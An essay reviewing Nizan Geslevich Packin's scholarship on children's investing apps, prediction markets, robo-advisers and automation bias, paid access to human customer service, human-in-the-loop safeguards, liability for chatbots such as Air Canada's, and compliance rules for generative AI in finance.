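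Packin also thinks that the apps teach little about debt. Her example is Kwedit, a service from around 2010 that let children take virtual goods in online games and promise to pay later. A child who couldn't pay could use a feature named "Pass the Duck" to send the bill to a parent or another relative, and not much happened if nobody paid. This taught children that debts are optional, which is a terrible lesson, but Kwedit was a payment service. A child who buys a share with birthday money doesn't learn that lesson, though she doesn't learn about debt either.

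### Does early investing teach financial skills?

Supporters of these apps say that children learn by doing and most will otherwise learn very little. Packin cites a 2020 survey in which only 17 percent of high schools required personal finance. She also cites research in which young people did better on questions about money if their parents had discussed saving and investing with them. Those parents also tended to be richer and better educated, so it is hard to know how much the conversations helped.

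Packin uses several older studies to argue that financial education often disappoints. In one, people who took retirement classes felt better informed but did no better on tests. In another, employees left a class planning to save more but mostly didn't. Lauren Willis, a law professor, argues that such courses can even make people overconfident. Packin concludes that lawmakers should stop searching for effective financial education for children and instead look for rules that protect them.

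That goes too far. A 2022 review by Tim Kaiser and colleagues combined 76 randomized experiments and found that financial education improved both knowledge and behavior on average. The experiments tested educational programs, not trading accounts, so they support a class on budgeting more than a brokerage app with badges. The sensible compromise is to let children own investments but remove features that encourage constant trading. Packin comes close to this in her conclusion, where she calls for careful, strict design of products that children can use.

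She proposes a new digital agency for oversight or, failing that, a leading role for the CFPB. The second option looks worse now than it did in 2023, because the CFPB so readily turned against its own open banking rule.

### From game-like investing to prediction markets

The market for children's finance has kept growing, as Packin expected. The crypto exchange Binance now has an app for children as young as six. CryptoSlate's *Binance wants kids in crypto but its app creates a psychological imprint* warns that the app's colors, animations and badges could carry habits from adult trading apps over to children. UNICEF's *When spending and investing feel like play* describes a similar mixture of entertainment and finance, including memecoins.

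In 2025 Packin and Sharon Rabinovitz extended the subject beyond children in *All Bets Are On*, a law review article on addiction, prediction markets and "financial gambling". On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 11 cents, traders think the event has roughly an 11 percent chance of happening. Sharifi's *Betting on the Future* cites the article to support the point that these markets can provide useful information about world events and the economy.

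Bets on prediction markets can draw on inside information. Sharifi describes a trader who bet on the prediction market Polymarket that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would soon be out of office. The market odds had been 11 percent. US forces captured Maduro hours after the bet, and the trader made more than $400,000. Trading on these platforms reached $44 billion in 2025.

Packin pointed out in 2023 that most trading apps and paid game features fall outside US gambling law even when they feel like gambling. Prediction markets have built a large business on that gap. Kalshi, one of the biggest, operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else). After winning a court fight in 2024 over contracts on control of Congress, it began offering contracts on sports. Nevada and Maryland objected that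 this was unlicensed gambling. Kalshi replied that federal law overrides state gambling rules. In 2025 a federal judge in Nevada at first agreed, but one in Maryland did not.

The label affects who may take part. Most states with legal sports betting set the minimum age at 21, but Kalshi accepts customers at 18.

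## Automated advice, customer service and generative AI

A new customer of a robo-adviser first answers questions about her age, income, goals and tolerance for losses. The software then picks a mix of funds to match, usually cheap index funds, and trades to keep the mix on target as prices move, with little or no human involvement. Packin wrote about automated investing in her Forbes column of 18 December 2018, *Why We Still Want Humans, And Not (Just) Robots, To Invest Our Money*, and in a 2019 piece for the Wall Street Journal, *Why Investors Should Be Wary of Automated Advice*. *Consumer Finance and AI* (Packin, 2020) makes the argument at length.

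### Why people stop checking

Packin accepts that algorithms often give good advice, but she worries that people who take it stop asking anyone else. She connects this tendency to automation bias, the habit of following a computer's recommendation instead of looking for information. The habit usually makes sense, because the software is right most of the time and checking takes time and money. But people come to treat the software's results almost as scientific facts, and a second opinion starts to seem pointless.

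To test this, she surveyed 800 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. She asked them to imagine investing either 15 or 60 percent of their savings. Half read that their recommendation came from a "reputable stockbroker", and half that it came from a "reputable online automated investment advisor". The second group was more confident that the recommendation was the best possible, whichever amount they were investing. Packin then told everyone that the investment had fallen by 30 percent. The automated adviser's group was still more willing to use the same service again.

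The wording may explain part of the result. Stockbrokers make money by selling investments, and Packin notes that people trust bankers and business executives much less than doctors or teachers. Her survey may therefore have measured distrust of stockbrokers as well as trust in software. She also concedes that Mechanical Turk workers are probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

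A bigger gap is that she never asked whether anyone would seek a second opinion. The survey therefore doesn't show that confident people check less, though it is reasonable to think so. Her best financial example of people failing to check is a mortgage study in which not comparing lenders cost the average home buyer about $300 a year, but people neglected to shop around for loans long before they had algorithms to trust.

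Packin also discusses contrary evidence from experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it did better than they did. The two results are compatible, since Dietvorst's participants were choosing between the algorithm and their own judgment, and someone might trust software less than herself but more than a stockbroker.

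### Second opinions that repeat the first

Checking a second source helps only if it can catch the first one's mistakes. Packin illustrates this with a traveler whose navigation app, Waze, shows a 50-minute drive to the station, too long for her to catch her train. She checks Google Maps and gets the same answer, not realizing that Google owns Waze and has combined parts of the two services. Her taxi driver has just come from the station and knows that a closed street is about to reopen, so another route would take 30 minutes.

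Suppose two financial advisers each give bad advice one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only one time in a hundred. If they rely on the same model and data, both will be wrong almost one time in ten, and the customer will feel reassured because they agree.

Packin's evidence for this is mostly the Waze story, but the problem could be serious in finance. Consumer Watchdog's *Hallucinating Risk* (2024) warns that a few powerful banks relying on a couple of algorithms could set off a recession. That is a campaign group's forecast, but even without a recession, an individual investor could get the same bad answer from two apps.

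Packin thinks a second opinion doesn't have to come from a person. Another algorithm may be better if it uses different data and assumptions, because a human reviewer who has already seen the first answer will tend to agree with it. She compares such reviewers to jurors whom a judge has told to ignore something they heard. Although her column's title favors humans, in her paper she mostly argues for a second opinion that is independent of the first.

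Packin's remedies are meant to make automated advice easier to check. Advice tools would have to show, as far as possible, the data and assumptions behind a recommendation and offer alternatives. Outsiders would audit the software, perhaps for "bug bounties" (rewards for finding faults). Users would see a "second opinion warning" that another system might reach a different conclusion. People who accept every recommendation would get more of these warnings through "hypernudges", the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term for prompts that adapt to data about each user.

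Hypernudges are an odd choice, since they use another opaque algorithm to steer people who already defer to algorithms. The companies best placed to build them also sell the advice and have little reason to send customers elsewhere. Showing customers the assumptions behind the advice is a better idea. An investor who can see that her retirement plan assumes growth of 7 percent a year can change the rate to 4 percent and see whether she could still afford to retire.

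### Cheap software and conflicted humans

The main argument for robo-advisers is their lower price. A typical one charges about 0.25 percent of a customer's assets each year, while a human adviser often charges about 1 percent. On $50,000, that is $125 versus $500. Many human advisers also turn away accounts this small, so for many customers the realistic alternative is no adviser. Packin cites a 2018 study by Francesco D'Acunto and colleagues, which found that robo-advice reduced but didn't eliminate common investing biases.

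Human advisers also have conflicts of interest. Packin quotes the law professor Rory Van Loo on the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders paid brokers to steer home buyers toward costlier loans. Van Loo argues more broadly that algorithms may do the same. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that Schwab advertised as having no advisory fee. The service kept part of each portfolio in cash, and Schwab made money by lending that cash. According to the SEC, Schwab's own analysis showed that this would leave clients worse off under most market conditions.

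Chatbots have since moved automated advice well beyond choosing funds. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* cites a 2026 survey by the bank TD in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10 percent a year earlier. "Help manage" could mean anything from planning a grocery budget to choosing a pension. In the United States, a robo-adviser that manages money generally has a legal duty to act in its clients' interest, but a general chatbot usually has no such duty.

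In Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, a finance professor makes an argument close to Packin's and improves on it. A user who sees a chatbot make an obvious mistake loses confidence and looks for a person to ask, but has no reason to do so when a wrong answer is fluent and confident. The professor thinks chatbots' mistakes about money are usually of the second kind. The difference explains how the same person can distrust algorithms in one situation and rely on them too much in another.

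According to Consumer Reports (2026), fewer than one in ten Americans completely trust financial companies to use AI responsibly, and 57 percent think existing law doesn't adequately protect them from AI's risks in financial services.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment with a large German savings bank, is a better test than an imaginary stockbroker. Customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a human banker who had the final say. They were more likely to follow the advice that involved a banker, especially on riskier investments. This supports the title of Packin's Forbes column better than her own survey does. Uncomfortably, the banker's involvement worked mainly by making the advice more appealing, not by convincing customers that it was more accurate.

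### Paying to reach a person

Ori Freiman, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada, and Geslevich Packin discussed customer service in their Forbes column *Automation's Hidden Costs* (22 May 2023). Geslevich Packin returned to the subject alone in *Paywalling humans* (2025), a law journal article about companies that turn human service into a premium product.

The change can happen gradually. A company first sends all calls to an automated menu or a chatbot, which can handle simple requests such as checking a balance. It then needs fewer staff, so anyone with an unusual problem waits longer. Once the wait is long enough, the company can sell quick access to a person through a fee, a subscription or a minimum balance.

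Schwab, for example, has charged $25 for a stock trade made with a broker's help and no commission for one made online. In 2023, Meta began selling subscriptions that included a real person's help with Facebook and Instagram accounts. Betterment, a US robo-adviser, has offered customers with at least $100,000 regular access to human planners through a premium plan.

Packin expects the harm to fall mostly on poor, elderly and disabled customers, who may be less able to pay and are more likely to need help from a person. A voice menu may not understand someone with a speech impairment, and a chatbot is little use to someone who struggles to read small text. According to Baruch College, Packin wrote a 2021 article on AI systems that discriminate against disabled people.

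Lévesque (2024), in *Analog Privilege*, describes how elites in the same system avoid AI and get personal treatment instead. Her account extends beyond paid service. A bank may give an important client a direct phone number without charging for it, so a ban on fees would leave some of this inequality in place.

Automation can still make customer service cheaper and faster. A chatbot can answer at any hour, and by handling simple questions it frees employees for harder ones. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents and had cut the average time to resolve a problem from 11 minutes to under 2. In May 2025, though, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

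Packin doesn't oppose automation, but she wants technology to support human staff instead of replacing them, and clear rules to keep human help affordable. It would help to separate two kinds of fee. Charging more for an hour with a financial planner is ordinary pricing for a more expensive service. It is much harder to defend charging a customer to speak to someone after the bank's software has wrongly locked their account, because the customer is paying for the bank's mistake. A company that can charge such a fee also has less reason to fix its software.

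### What a human in the loop needs

Packin's proposed safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated process and can intervene. That person's role can easily become a formality. Her 2020 paper quotes a customer who called his bank repeatedly after its fraud software locked his account. The staff told him they couldn't do anything, because the algorithm would always lock an account after that number of transactions.

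So the employee needs the authority to change the result, the records to see what went wrong and enough time to review them. Packin's doubts about human reviewers also apply here, since an employee who sees the software's decision first may simply approve it. For serious decisions, a company could have her examine the case before she sees the automated result, though this would be slower and reduce the savings.

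European lawmakers have gone furthest toward a right to human help. Since 19 June 2026, an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance has let consumers using online tools, such as chatbots or robo-advisers, ask for a human before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In December 2025, Spain passed a broader customer service law that gives customers of large companies a right to speak to a person.

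In August 2024, the US CFPB announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it had not issued the rule when the Trump administration took office. A Senate bill from July 2025, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would make companies disclose their use of AI and transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. A call center in another country could solve many customers' problems just as well, but the bill is also about jobs, as its name suggests.

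### Who answers for an AI product

Packin and Freiman had already argued in a 2022 Toronto Star article, *Artificial intelligence products cannot be moral agents*, that developers, not AI products, must answer for the harm those products cause. A moral agent is someone who can understand right and wrong and deserves blame for a bad choice. There is also a practical case for this position. A chatbot has no money to compensate anyone, so blaming it would let the company avoid responsibility and leave the victim with nothing.

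Air Canada tried a similar defense. Its website chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sought a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to compensate him.

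The ruling supports Packin and Freiman's main point but also shows that "developers" is too narrow. Moffatt's claim was against the airline that used the chatbot, regardless of who had built it. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to customers. It makes sense for customers to have a claim against the company they dealt with, which can then try to recover the money from its suppliers.

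### The generative AI pieces of 2024

In 2024, Packin wrote more about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Her Forbes column *Observing OpenAI's Affair With Musk: A Legal Drama Unfolds* is about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. He sued in February 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned their promise to develop AI for the public's benefit and were pursuing profit instead. He dropped the case that June and filed a new one in federal court in August.

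The dispute overlaps with Packin's research on corporate governance, particularly on board observers. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

The verdict went against Musk in May 2026. Because a trial verdict decides one plaintiff's claims and sets no precedent for other courts, it did not settle what an AI company owes to the nonprofit it grew out of, or who can enforce a founding promise to serve the public. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, have their own powers in such cases.

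Two other 2024 pieces, which may not have run in Forbes, cover chatbot data leaks and the effects of AI agents and chatbots on US elections. (An AI agent carries out tasks, such as sending messages or making purchases, as well as answering questions.) Baruch lists no academic paper by Packin on either subject that would show what she argued.

Chatbots can leak information in fairly ordinary ways. An employee may paste a customer's details into an outside service that stores them. Or a company may connect a chatbot to its internal files without properly limiting what each user can see, so someone gets an answer based on records she had no right to read. Banks hold income records, account numbers and transaction histories, so a leak could be especially damaging for their customers.

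Little of Packin's writing on generative AI is directly about finance. The Musk case is about corporate control, the elections piece is about politics, and her work on paid access to humans deals with customer service in general. Of her three Forbes columns on automation and AI, only the one on robo-advisers is mainly about financial services.

Packin's most closely related paper is *Emerging Compliance in the Generative Decentralized Era*, published in 2025 in the Brooklyn Journal of Corporate, Financial & Commercial Law. She also presented work on emerging compliance at a University of Pennsylvania workshop on AI and finance.

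Financial firms that use AI must first comply with the rules that already apply to them. A US lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons, and can't just say that a model made the decision. Banks must protect customers' information, and brokerages must supervise what they tell clients. In June 2024 FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerages, reminded its members that its rules still apply when they use generative AI, including tools from outside suppliers. A brokerage that buys a chatbot therefore has to test a system it didn't build and may not be able to inspect.
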